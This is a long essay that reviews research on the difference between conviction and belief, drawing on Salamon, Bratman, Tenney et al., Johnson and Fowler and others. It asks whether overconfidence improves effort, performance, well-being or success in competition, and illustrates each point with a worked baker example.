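Anna Salamon, who helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, once asked some volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment", and at the time she thought they had misunderstood the question. In *Believing In* (2024), she argues that they were naming things they believed in, which is a different and equally legitimate notion. To believe in something, in her sense, is to invest in it, or to expect that investing in it will bring good results.

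One of Salamon's examples is Bob, who is opening a bakery. He is deeply committed to it and will probably stick with it through considerable hardship, but he won't be very surprised if it fails. Someone who asks only for his odds would miss how committed he is. Salamon thinks people should prefer to believe in good things, though how good a thing is has no bearing on how likely it is unless the belief affects the outcome. Evidence still matters to someone who believes in something. If Bob's plans assume 200 customers a day, his shop has to be able to serve that many, and he should learn from what happens.

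Salamon also describes writing a difficult email. She aims to finish in three hours, although she expects it to take ten on average. The target helps her decide how long to spend on each word and whether a paragraph needs rewriting. If she worked as though she had ten hours, she might waste several minutes on an unimportant sentence. Three hours is roughly how long the email takes if nothing goes wrong, and the average is much higher because many things can slow her down and almost nothing can speed her up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it takes three hours, a 30% chance that it takes ten and a 20% chance that it takes 27.5. The average is

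0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 27.5 = 10 hours.

She can use the three-hour target while she writes and the ten-hour forecast to tell the recipient when to expect a reply. The target causes trouble only if she also uses it as a forecast.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

In 1992 the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman each described a related attitude that they called acceptance. Cohen took belief to be a disposition to feel that a claim is true, and acceptance to be a policy of using the claim as a premise. People can choose what they accept, though not what they believe. To defend her client, a lawyer can accept that he is innocent whether or not she believes it.

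Bratman stressed that a person can reasonably accept different things in different contexts while her beliefs stay the same. In one of his examples, five contractors on a building project each give a price between $8,000 and $10,000. Someone who needs to be sure she can afford the work might take it for granted that each will charge $10,000, and budget $50,000. If a friend then offered a prize for the closest guess at the total, she might guess $45,000. The two figures are consistent because running out of money halfway through is much worse than having some left over, while the prize rewards only accuracy.

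Acceptance would let the baker assume that her shop will last when she trains an apprentice, but not when she decides how much to keep in reserve. That is safer than the automatic kind of belief that Ross and Schroeder describe, because she chooses where to rely on the assumption. But it takes more effort, since she has to remember which assumptions belong to which decisions.

Acceptance does not give people the energy they hope to get from certainty. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and still defend him half-heartedly. To replace certainty completely, a baker would need to accept some claims in order to plan, and also find the conviction to get up at four in the morning.

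### Sounding sure about uncertain things

Certainty might also help the baker persuade a lender. Galef answers this by distinguishing epistemic confidence, which is how sure a person is that something is true, from social confidence, which is how self-assured she seems. Someone with social confidence speaks in a confident tone, looks at ease and takes charge. Galef thinks that leaders need social confidence but can do without high epistemic confidence. (The later section on competition covers the experiments on this.)

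Her main example is Jeff Bezos, who put Amazon's chance of success at about 30%, the same as the baker's. He started from an estimate that 10% of internet startups succeed and raised it to account for his abilities and his idea. He told early investors that the company had about a 70% chance of failing. Galef found that people who invested anyway explained their decision by talking about his passion, his energy and how well he knew the market.

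Bezos's example shows that a founder can admit to poor odds and still raise money, but not that admitting them never deters investors. People who heard the 70% figure and declined to invest are less likely to have told their story, and founders who were just as candid but failed are harder to find. Bezos could also offer investors a chance of enormous returns. A lender who can get back only the loan plus interest has more reason to worry about a 70% chance of failure.

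Galef makes a similar point about motivation. Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX about a 10% chance of success each, but thought success would be valuable enough to make them worth trying. Galef thinks such calculations matter when people decide whether to take a risk and when they look back on the decision. She does not claim that they keep people motivated through an ordinary working day, when people are more likely to be thinking about a deadline or the next product.

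Small changes of wording can keep a confident speaker honest. Podcast host Spencer Greenberg contrasts a founder who says "we're going to be the best in the world" with one who says that this is the goal. Listeners hardly notice the difference, but the second founder is telling the truth. The similarity may also be a reason for caution, because a lender who hears the goal as a forecast could be as misled as if the founder had made one.

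Salamon suggests a stricter test of whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker came to make it. Suppose the baker tells a new assistant that she believes in the shop. She has not deceived him if he would still take the job after hearing that the odds are 30%, but if he would turn it down, she should tell him the odds.

### Whether people can learn to keep them apart

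People's feelings often don't match their beliefs. A horror film can frighten people who know they are safe. But the film produces the fear for them and ends after two hours, while the baker would have to produce conviction deliberately and keep it up for years.

The evidence that people can learn to separate conviction from belief comes mostly from those who say they have. Soares says he mainly stopped interfering with his own feelings. When he begins to feel hopeful about something, he no longer crushes the feeling by reminding himself that it will probably fail. He adds that what works varies widely between people. Salamon learned partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying her hardest to win while knowing she probably wouldn't. She found this hard at first because missing a target hurt her pride. She mentions two other people who report learning something similar, though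 each describes it differently, and asks readers for more examples, especially from teams.

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, describes how he gets himself out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments, puts that image into his plan for what to do next, and lets his body carry it out. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and doesn't raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up. He rarely uses the method and expects that almost nobody else could reproduce it. He concedes that people who convince themselves their beliefs will come true may get the same result, because the belief changes the plan. On his account, then, self-deception may be easier to learn than his method.

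The difficulty also comes up in the replies to *Confidence In Opinions, Intensity In Opinion*, a post that advises people in business to pursue a plan intensely even if they are only 80% sure of it. One reader agreed that people should put full effort into risky plans that are worth the risk, but said that this is psychologically much harder when they acknowledge the uncertainty. This reader found optimism pleasant and motivating, and asked how to feel it about such plans. Another suggested making the number more vivid, for instance by asking whether one could bear a talk going disastrously one time in five. This might help someone accept the risk, but it could also dampen the enthusiasm the first reader wanted.

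Some people doubt that conviction can be separated from belief. One reader of *Believing In* suggested that telling oneself an email will take three hours may be "semi-self-aware self-deception". Salamon's other decisions would help show whether it is. If she keeps the evening free because she expects the email to take longer, her three-hour target has not replaced her forecast, but it probably has if she promises to send the email by dinner.

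Pascal's advice is a more serious problem for the view because it relies on people's tendency to come to believe what they practise. If that tendency is strong, a baker who spends every morning acting and feeling as if she is bound to succeed may slowly start to expect success. She could guard against this by writing down her credence and her reasons each month, and comparing her credence with the estimate of someone who has seen the same accounts. If her credence keeps rising while the accounts stay the same, her conviction is affecting her belief.

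Introspection can't show how common this is, because a person whose credence has drifted will usually think her new estimate is right. Better evidence could come from an experiment that trained some swimmers to race with conviction while keeping the odds in mind, encouraged others to be certain of winning, and left a third group alone. The researchers would time the races and offer the swimmers bets to find out what they really expected. If the first group swam as fast as the second and bet more sensibly, false certainty would have been unnecessary. If swimmers got faster only when they also bet too much on themselves, conviction would be much harder to separate from belief than Soares and Salamon think.

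## Whether extra confidence improves effort, performance and well-being

The baker suspects that only people who never doubted their shops get through years of early mornings. Even if she is right, she may gain nothing by copying their confidence.

Confident people can succeed more often than doubtful ones even when confidence has no effect, because skilled people tend to know that they are good. Suppose that 100 bakers open shops and half of them are skilled. A skilled baker has a 50% chance of success and an unskilled one has a 10% chance, however confident they are. If 40 of the skilled bakers and 10 of the unskilled ones are sure of success, then on average 21 of the 50 confident bakers will succeed (20 skilled and one unskilled), compared with 9 of the 50 doubtful ones (five skilled and four unskilled).

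Success can also make people more confident. If a bakery fills up in its first month, its owner becomes more confident, and a researcher who interviews her a year later can't tell from her confidence and her full shop which came first. To learn what confidence itself does, researchers have to change it at random, so that the more confident group doesn't start out more skilled or successful. They usually do this by giving people feedback that depends partly or wholly on chance.

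### Whom people want to be optimistic

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) began *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* by asking when people recommend optimism. Participants read about someone applying for an academic award, investing in a new business, having open-heart surgery or hosting a party. They learned the person's true chance of success, such as 65%, and moved a slider to show what the person should think it was.

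When the person had important decisions to make, such as how to plan her other finances, participants recommended a belief about 2 percentage points above the truth, a difference that was not statistically significant. When she needed motivation to work hard, they recommended one about 8 points too high. In a second version, participants estimated the true chance themselves, then recommended a belief about 3 points above their estimate for someone making decisions and 13 points above it for someone who needed motivation. In effect, they advised people to judge the odds accurately while deciding and overestimate them afterwards. This is hard for a bakery owner to do, because she needs motivation every morning and has decisions to make every week.

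Another 305 people estimated how much a person's outlook would change her prospects. The best information put her chance of success at 70%. If she thought it was 85%, participants expected her real chance to rise by 3.4 percentage points when the outcome depended largely on her own actions, but by only 0.5 points when it did not, for example because she was a silent investor in someone else's business. So most of them expected optimism to work through what the optimist does.

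Participants also expected pessimism to lower her chance of success more than optimism would raise it. If she thought her chance was 55%, they expected her actual chance to fall by 9.7 points when she had control and by 6.5 when she had little. The second figure is odd, since a silent investor's pessimism should have little effect on the business. Perhaps some participants took her pessimism as a sign that she had noticed something wrong.

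### What optimism did for test scores

Tenney and colleagues then tested whether optimism works as well as people expect. In the first experiment, 102 people guessed the ages of strangers from photographs. After a practice round, the researchers told a random half that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and told the other half 30%. Both figures were unrelated to their practice scores, which averaged 52%. A separate group of observers learned how the experiment worked, including that the figures had been assigned at random. They could win money by predicting the scores accurately. The researchers repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, first online and then in person.

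In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the group that heard 70% and the second for the group that heard 30%.

| Test | Score they expected | Score they got | Score observers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 66%, 44% | 43%, 39% | 61%, 47% |
| Mathematics, online | 68%, 47% | 45%, 44% | 67%, 55% |
| Mathematics, in person | 70%, 57% | 54%, 54% | 76%, 47% |

None of the differences in actual scores was statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, the age-guessing test could easily have missed a benefit of a few points, but the 14-point gap that the observers predicted is well outside its margin of error. When the researchers told new observers exactly what each group had expected, these observers still predicted a 14-point gap, so the first observers weren't wrong simply because they overestimated how optimistic the feedback had made people.

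In another mathematics test, the people who heard 30% scored higher than those who heard 70%, by 45% to 38%. This was probably luck, since the 30% group had also done slightly better in the practice round, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for that.

The people who heard 30% did not become gloomy. In the first two tests they expected scores of 44% and 47% and got 39% and 44%, so they were roughly accurate. The other group was far too confident and did little or no better. Each extra point of expected score went with about 0.15 points of actual score in the age-guessing test and about 0.06 in the online mathematics test, compared with the 0.4 used in the invented formula for the bakery.

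### Longer searching with little more to show for it

Confidence might help most with persistence, but a short test with a time limit gives people little chance to persist. Tenney and colleagues therefore gave 310 people twelve pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, in which a man in a striped jumper is hidden in a crowded scene, and let them give up on a picture whenever they liked. Beforehand, the researchers told a random half that they would probably do better than 75% of people, and the rest that they would probably finish in the bottom 25%.

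The more optimistic group searched for 15.0 minutes on average, compared with 12.4 for the other group, a statistically significant difference. They found Waldo 5.6 times, compared with 5.3 for the other group, but this difference was not significant. Observers had expected 8.1 finds for the more optimistic group and 6.1 for the other. Taken at face value, the extra two and a half minutes yielded finds at about a quarter of the rate of the first twelve, presumably because people had already found the easy ones.

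An earlier experiment by Bouffard-Bouchard, which Tenney and colleagues describe, had a similar result. Bouffard-Bouchard gave 64 students false feedback about how they compared with others on a word task. The students who were told they compared well attempted more problems but did not get more of them right.

Persistence could help much more in running a bakery than in solving a picture puzzle. A baker who keeps going for a third year may build up regular customers, which no experiment lasting under an hour can measure. She may also lose money for another year because nobody nearby wants bread. Tenney and colleagues accept that optimism might help more where effort alone decides the result. Their experiments do show that persisting longer doesn't necessarily improve performance, and that people who admire confidence tend to assume it does.

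They also found a likely reason for the mistake. Nine students estimated the mathematics scores of 99 test-takers from short profiles, which included each person's age, practice score, time spent and either their optimism or the score they expected. The students treated optimism as a much better guide to the score than it was. Practice scores and how hard people had found the test were both more closely linked to performance than optimism was.

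### When confidence raises effort and when it lowers it

Confidence should increase effort when a more able person gets more out of each extra hour of work. A baker who sells everything she makes will expect an hour at the oven to bring in twice as much if she thinks she can make 40 loaves in it rather than 20, so she will want to work longer.

Confidence should reduce effort when greater ability means less work is needed. Suppose the baker has an order for 120 loaves and wants only to fill it. If she thinks she can make 40 an hour, she will start three hours before the customer arrives. But if she can make only 30, she will have 90 loaves ready. Anyone who works towards a fixed target and then stops can make this mistake. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, mention research on cab drivers who seem to set a loose daily income target and go home when they reach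 it.

Their own experiment paid people for each piece of work, so ability and effort reinforced each other. Participants in Bonn dragged sliders on a screen to the middle of a scale, judging the position by eye, and earned 5 cents for each one they placed correctly. After 220 sliders, they had placed about 39 correctly on average but thought they had placed about 107. Of the 176 people in the analysis, 166 were clearly overconfident, even after the researchers allowed for luck in the scores. The researchers then told a random half their true scores and let everyone do up to 20 more screens of 11 sliders. Participants could leave at any time.

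The overconfident people who learned their scores did 13 more screens on average, about 19% fewer than the 16 done by those who did not. They also worked less carefully. Their success rate fell from 18% to 15%, while the other group's fall from 18% to 16% was not significant. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch found that learning the score made no further difference once they accounted for how productive people now believed they were, which is evidence against disappointment as part of the explanation.

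This is good evidence that overconfidence can make people work more, but not that it benefits them. Someone who thinks she places half the sliders correctly expects to earn about 28 cents per screen, but at a success rate of 18% she earns about 10. People who learned this and went home early probably made a better decision than those who stayed because they thought they were earning nearly three times their actual pay. The researchers make the same point about their basic model, in which an overconfident person works beyond the point where the extra pay is worth the effort, though an employer who profits from that work might still prefer not to tell her.

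### Confidence in what one knows and in how fast one learns

A person can be confident both in what they know and in their ability to learn, and the two can have opposite effects. Fischer and Sliwka (2018), in *Confidence in Knowledge or Confidence in the Ability to Learn*, gave 645 people in Cologne, nearly all of them students, two tests. One tested their existing knowledge by asking them to rank cities by population, and the other tested how well they could memorise made-up codes for cities. Participants then saw their score on each test with a random whole number between −2 and 2 added. They knew about the added number but not its value, so they had reason to take the score seriously but couldn't correct it. Each extra random point on the memory test made participants rank their own memory about 8 percentile points higher, and each extra random point on the knowledge test made them rank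 their knowledge about 6 percentile points higher.

In a final test on city populations, everyone who beat half of the others won €10. To prepare, students could spend up to €3 on lists of populations. They then had 15 minutes to memorise the lists or look at cartoons. Fischer and Sliwka used only the differences in confidence that came from the random numbers, to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of being good at the test.

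Students who were more confident in their memory bought more information. For each 10 percentile points of extra confidence, those with below-average knowledge spent about 12 cents more and the rest about 9 cents more. The average student spent €1.36.

Greater confidence in their existing knowledge led students with below-average knowledge to spend about 15 cents more, while the same increase led better-informed students to spend about 9 cents less. The groups differed because of the prize. A student who thinks she is far below the standard sees little point in learning a few more populations until good news makes the prize seem attainable. A student who already thinks she is near the top feels less need to study and can look at the cartoons instead.

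The final results followed the same pattern. An extra 10 percentile points of confidence in their knowledge raised the weaker students by about 5 percentile points in the final ranking and lowered the stronger ones by about 3. More confidence in their memories raised the weaker students by about 3 points but had no clear effect on the others. The falls in spending and ranking among the stronger students were only weakly significant.

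The gains for the weaker students are the best evidence in this group of experiments that confidence can improve results as well as effort. However, the random numbers lowered confidence as often as they raised it, so some of the gain may come from easing excessive doubt. The results suggest that if the baker wants to work harder, she should be confident that she can learn to make better croissants. That belief gives her a reason to practise, unlike the belief that her croissants are already the best in town.

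### Who gains from an overconfident worker

When two people share what they earn, each tends to work too little, because half the reward for any extra effort goes to the other. An overconfident worker may make up for this, though he loses something by doing so.

Suppose a worker with ability *a* who puts in effort *e* earns 2*a*√*e* for himself and the same amount for his teammate. The square root means that each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. The effort costs him *e*. If he thinks his ability is *x*, he chooses *e* to make

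2*x*√*e* − *e*

as large as possible. The extra reward from a little more effort is *x*/√*e* and the extra cost is 1, so he stops when √*e* = *x*, which means that *e* = *x*². If his true ability is 1, he actually nets 2*x* − *x*², and his teammate gains 2*x*.

| Ability he thinks he has | His effort | What he nets | What his teammate gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
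| 1 (accurate) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | 6 | 3 |

If a worker thinks he is twice as able as he is, he works four times as hard. His net gain falls from 1 to 0, while his teammate's rises from 2 to 4. The pair's total rises by 1, but only the teammate benefits. If the worker overrates himself threefold, the pair are no better off in total than if he had judged his ability accurately.

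If both workers think they are twice as able as they are, each gets nothing from his own effort and 4 from the other's. That is better than the total of 3 (1 from his own effort and 2 from the other's) that each would get if both were accurate. But a worker who stayed accurate while his teammate was overconfident would get 5. So two people might benefit from being overconfident together, although each would benefit more if only the other were overconfident.

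A worker's overconfidence could still benefit him if teammates' efforts reinforce each other, because a teammate who expects him to work hard then has a reason to work harder too. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) tested a model of this kind in *The role of self-confidence in teamwork*. In their main experiment, 240 people took a 46-question general knowledge quiz, half of them an easy version and half a hard one. Participants overestimated their rank in a group of twelve by 1.2 places on average after the easy quiz and underestimated it by about 0.5 after the hard one, as Moore and Healy's account of overplacement predicts.

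They then worked in pairs at a computer game in which each player clicked to move a tray and catch falling balls. Every click cost money. Each catch earned more the higher the player had ranked in the quiz and the more balls the teammate had caught, and the two players split the revenue equally. Players saw their teammate's true rank and the rank the teammate had guessed, so they could tell whether the teammate was overconfident, but they never learned their own true rank.

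Players who had taken the easy quiz made 24.4 clicks per round, compared with 20.1 for those who had taken the hard one, a 21.1% increase in effort. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for how able the players thought they were, which is what we would expect if confidence was responsible. An easy quiz might also put people in a good mood, so the researchers ran another version in which players knew their true ranks. The easy quiz then raised effort by only 8.5%, which was not statistically significant, though mood could still account for part of the 21.1%. Part of the difference also comes from players who underrated themselves after the hard quiz, so it would probably be smaller if the comparison were with people who rated themselves accurately.

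The extra effort produced less than its size suggests. After the easy quiz, catches were 4.8% higher, team revenue was 6.4% higher and individual earnings were 4.0% higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A more detailed analysis of how far each player over- or underrated himself found clearer signs of a benefit, mostly for the teammate. A player earned significantly more when his teammate was more overconfident.

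His own earnings first rose with his confidence and then fell, as the model predicts, but this pattern was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for differences such as age, gender and attitude to risk. The teammates' behavior gives another reason to doubt that moderate overconfidence helped the overconfident player. In the model, it raises his earnings only because his teammate responds by working harder. Bruhin and colleagues found that players worked harder alongside more able teammates, but found no sign that they did so for teammates who overestimated their own ability.

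### Choosing the wrong work and blaming the wrong cause

Confidence also affects which work people take on. *Confidence and Career Choices* (Barron and Gravert, 2019) reports an experiment in which people whose confidence was randomly increased more often chose pay that depended heavily on their ability. This harmed the workers with low ability.

Suppose a bakery offers its staff either $100 a day or $5 for each cake they decorate. Someone who can decorate 15 cakes a day but thinks she can manage 25 will choose to be paid by the cake and earn $75, which is $25 less than the daily rate. Someone who can manage 25 but thinks she can do only 15 will take the $100, when she could have earned $125 by the cake. A manager who gives everyone the same pep talk could therefore help workers like the second and hurt workers like the first.

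Overconfidence can eventually reduce effort if it leads people to misread their early results. In *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, Drobner and Orhun (2023) designed an experiment, with a planned 2,000 participants, in which beliefs about ability could affect effort only through what people concluded about outside conditions. *Misguided Effort* (2025) reports evidence that when early results depend on both ability and outside conditions, overconfident and underconfident people draw wrong conclusions about how much their effort helps, and later choose the wrong amount of it.

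Suppose a baker's skill brings in $100 a day at her market stall, and each hour she spends handing out samples brings in another $20. After five hours of samples, she has made $200. If she is overconfident and thinks her skill alone brought in $150, she will credit the samples with only $50, or $10 an hour. If an hour of her time is worth $15, she will stop handing them out, although each hour was making her $5 better off. An underconfident baker who thinks her skill brought in only $50 will credit the samples with $30 an hour, and will keep handing them out even when an hour of her time is worth $25.

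Underconfidence also does harm when it stops people from trying at all. Suppose that, on the evidence, a baker has a 40% chance of being good at wedding cakes. Finding out would cost her $200 in time and ingredients, and if she is good, the cakes will bring in $2,000. Trying is worth $600 on average. But if she puts her chance at 5%, she expects to lose $100, so she never tries and never gets the evidence that might correct her. A baker who puts her chance at 90% will bake the cake and see how it turns out. Her estimate may be further off, but she is far more likely to discover the error.

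This is a reason to worry more about underconfidence when little is lost by trying and the result is easy to interpret. When the result is hard to interpret, experience may not correct overconfidence or underconfidence. In the ball-catching game, for example, players' earnings depended on their teammates' catches as well as their own. After eight rounds, players who had taken the easy quiz still overrated themselves by about 1.3 ranks, and those who had taken the hard one still underrated themselves by about 0.5.

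### Positive illusions and happiness

Overconfidence might make people happier even if it does nothing for their work. Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They held that these "positive illusions" help people be content, care about others and do productive work.

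Part of their case was that depressed people seemed to see some things more accurately. In a well-known 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, students judged how much control a button gave them over a green light. The depressed students were fairly accurate, while the others often thought they had control when they had none. Later work has weakened this evidence. *Depressive Realism* (2012), a meta-analysis by Michael Moore and David Fresco, combined 75 studies and found only a very small difference in accuracy. Both groups were too positive on average, though the depressed people were somewhat less so. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the button experiment with two new samples and did not find that depressed people were more accurate.

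In *Self-Deception Won't Make You Happy* (2009), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that psychologists' evidence for the benefits of positive illusions doesn't show that deceiving oneself is beneficial, because it often concerns something else, such as a mild tendency to rate oneself too highly or a belief that helps to make itself true. A baker can slightly overrate her friendliness without resisting any evidence, but she has to resist it to stay certain that her shop is thriving while the bills pile up. Van Leeuwen adds that false beliefs make it harder for people to get what they want, which is usually bad for their happiness. That argument is strongest for beliefs that guide important choices, since overrating one's singing, for example, probably does little harm to someone who sings only in the shower.

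The largest review supports Taylor and Brown on the narrower question of how people feel. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, by Michael Dufner and colleagues (2019), combined 299 samples totalling about 127,000 people. Those with inflated views of themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed, across ages and cultures. In studies that followed people over time, inflated self-views also predicted better adjustment later.

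But these findings are correlations, so they have the same weakness as the evidence about the confident bakers. Cheerfulness could lead people to rate both their talents and their lives generously. Following people over time makes it less likely that happiness came first, but it can't rule out every common cause, such as a secure job or a kind family. None of these studies changed the self-views of randomly chosen people and then measured their happiness years later.

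Tenney and colleagues suggest that the most definite benefit of optimism may be the pleasure of looking forward to a bright future, which doesn't depend on better performance. They also cite research finding that people feel more disappointed when results fall short of high expectations, and that giving up an unreachable goal is good for well-being. A baker who is sure of success might enjoy two years of planning her second shop. On the evidence she has, about 70 in 100 such bakers would then lose both the first shop and the second one they had looked forward to.

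## Whether extra confidence pays in competition and in the eyes of others

Most of the people in Tenney and colleagues' experiments worked alone, so optimism could help them only by improving their own work. But overconfidence could help a baker even if it never improved her bread, because rivals may leave her the best opportunities if she is bold, and lenders, customers and staff may think more of her if she seems sure of herself.

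### A contest for a market pitch

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) presents a mathematical model of how overconfidence might spread. In the model, two individuals come across something valuable, such as food or territory. Each claims it only if she thinks she is the stronger. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, the fight harms both, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither does, neither gets it.

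In the simpler version of the model, each individual is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a rival's strength, always by the same fixed amount. Overconfident individuals also overestimate their own strength. Successful individuals have more offspring or attract more imitators, so the most successful level of confidence becomes more common.

Suppose the prize is a pitch at a market worth $3,000, and a fight is a price war that costs each baker $1,000. The baker's strength is 54 points. Everyone misjudges rivals by ten points, and the rivals all overrate themselves by ten points.

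Her first rival has a strength of 50, which looks to the baker like either 60 or 40. If the baker is accurate about herself, she claims the pitch only when she sees a 40, which is half the time. The rival thinks her own strength is 60 and sees the baker as a 64 or a 44, so the rival also claims half the time. When the baker claims, she makes $3,000 if the rival doesn't, or $2,000 if the rival does and the baker wins the price war. That averages $2,500 per claim, but she claims only half the time, so she makes $1,250 on average. If she overrates herself by ten points, she claims every time and averages $2,500.

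The baker's second rival has a strength of 69, always claims, and would win any price war. To the baker, this rival looks like a 79 or a 59. If the baker judges her own strength accurately, she stays away and loses nothing, but if she is overconfident and thinks she is a 64, she starts a price war whenever the rival looks like a 59 and loses $500 on average.

Overconfidence earns her an extra $1,250 against the slightly weaker rival and costs her $500 against the much stronger one. Whether it pays overall depends on how the value of the prize, *r*, compares with the cost of a fight, *c*. The critical comparison is with an underconfident baker, who underrates herself by ten points. Against rivals up to 20 points weaker, she claims only half the time, while an overconfident baker always claims. The claims she misses would have been worth *r* − *c*/2 on average, so she gives up

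½(*r* − *c*/2).

Against rivals up to 20 points stronger, she never claims, while an overconfident baker starts a losing fight half the time. This saves her *c*/2. She meets both kinds of rival equally often, so overconfidence earns more when *r* − *c*/2 is greater than *c*, which means

*r*/*c* > 3/2.

Johnson and Fowler prove that above this ratio, a population that is overconfident by exactly the size of the error resists invasion by individuals with any other level of confidence. Between one-third and three-halves, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an accurate population is stable only if the errors are small. Below one-third, underconfidence can take over. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence wins above a ratio of about 0.7, and accuracy is stable only when costs and benefits balance exactly.

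The baker's gain comes partly at her rivals' expense. When she becomes overconfident, the rival with a strength of 50 goes from making $500 on average to losing $500. Overconfidence can also reduce what two bakers earn together. When the gap in strength is 15 points, two accurate bakers never fight, and the stronger one takes the whole $3,000. Two overconfident bakers fight half the time and together earn $2,000 on average. When the gap is four points, though, overconfidence raises their combined earnings from $1,750 to $2,000, because two accurate bakers sometimes each think the other is stronger and leave the pitch empty.

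The result depends on several assumptions, including that people misjudge their rivals. If they judged perfectly, the weaker one would always give way and there would be no fights. The model also assumes that nobody can see how confident a rival is, which rules out bluffing. It does not estimate what prizes were worth to early humans or what they lost by fighting. *Overconfidence is universal?* points out that the model also allows for underconfidence, and that Johnson and Fowler only speculated that prizes were valuable enough, relative to the losses from fighting, to favor overconfidence in the human past. Its own study tested four populations and found that overconfidence varied with the subject, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives.

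The most important assumption is that individuals claim the prize whenever they think they are stronger, regardless of its value. They can therefore be bolder only by overrating themselves.

### Bold actions without biased beliefs

An accurate baker who took the stakes into account would act just as boldly. Suppose she sees a rival who looks like a 59 but is equally likely to be a 69 or a 49. Claiming the pitch costs the baker $1,000 if the rival is a 69. If the rival is a 49, the rival claims half the time, and the baker gains $2,500 on average. Claiming is therefore worth $750 on average, so the baker should claim even though the rival looks stronger. The rule "claim unless the rival looks more than ten points stronger" leads to the same choices as overrating herself by ten points.

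The rule is also easier to adjust. If the pitch were worth only $1,000, claiming it against a rival who looks like a 59 would lose her $250 on average. An accurate baker would see this and stay away, but an overconfident one would still think she was stronger and claim it.

The same objection applies to a more general theory, called error management. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that natural selection favours biases when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. In their example, one long, thin object in ten is a snake and the rest are sticks. Moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, and failing to move away from a snake loses up to 50. If the loss is 50, a person should treat the object as a snake even if sticks are five times as likely as snakes to look the way it does.

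By the action threshold, she should move away if she thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that it is a snake, even if she does not believe it is one. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so their model does not distinguish someone who wrongly expects a snake from someone who is sensibly careful around sticks.

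*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) makes this objection in detail. Haselton and Nettle cite the finding that people hear approaching objects as arriving sooner than they do, which might protect them because it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early. They also warn against inferring beliefs from behaviour. A baker who enters every bread competition and usually loses may overrate her chances, but she may also know them exactly and think a chance at the prize is worth the small entry fee.

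In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) likewise distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes. They accept that biased beliefs can be optimal, but argue that explanations based on overestimating success in conflicts, or on deceiving oneself to deceive others, lack crucial elements. They think such a theory may have to explain how the mechanisms that produce behaviour limit what evolution can achieve.

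Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, agree that someone who could accurately estimate the harms and probabilities involved could manage with cautious actions alone. But they suggest that a biased belief might need less brainpower, produce a faster response or be easier to evolve from what the brain already does. Evolution might also get stuck with a bias because every small step towards a better solution would make things worse.

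These suggestions are plausible but have little direct evidence. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) used a model and an experiment to try to separate the two explanations. When one mistake had worse consequences than the other, people made the less serious mistake more often to avoid the worse one, as a person with accurate beliefs would. A cue meant to activate an evolved bias towards seeing intentions behind events had no detectable effect on people's choices.

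Even if evolution favoured overconfidence for these reasons, that would explain why people are overconfident, but it wouldn't give the baker a reason to become more so. She has time to write down what the pitch is worth and what a price war would cost.

Some organisations act on rules that are too cautious, and overconfidence can compensate for this. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) used a computer model of war and found that overconfident states came to predominate. One reason was that when states attacked only if they seemed overwhelmingly stronger, accurate states passed up many wars they would probably have won. A less demanding rule would have removed this advantage of overconfidence. The winners' gains came from the states they conquered, whether those states were accurate or overconfident.

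### When other people respond to the belief

A biased belief can have an effect that a shifted threshold can't if it changes how other people behave. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* models groups whose members repeatedly choose between a helpful action and a more selfish one, and learn from the rewards. Those who settle on the selfish action do better, so natural selection favours individuals who overvalue its rewards. Suppose two shops share a yard that one of the owners must clear of snow. If one owner hates shovelling more than it deserves, she will hold out longer, and her neighbour will learn to do it, saving her time at his expense. But her bias is about what she values, and she need not be wrong about how strong she is.

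The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Johnson and Fowler quote a description of self-deception as "hiding the truth from yourself to hide it more deeply from others". A baker who knows she is exaggerating to a lender may hesitate or look uncomfortable, which would not happen if she believed what she was saying.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in two experiments with 688 people in total, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Participants first did a difficult reasoning task. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face conversation, that they had done well. Before the conversations, everyone privately estimated their own performance. Those who expected to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the rest.

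To test whether confidence helped, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants feedback that was informative but partly random. Among people who had performed equally well, those who happened to get positive feedback became more confident and were more persuasive in the conversations.

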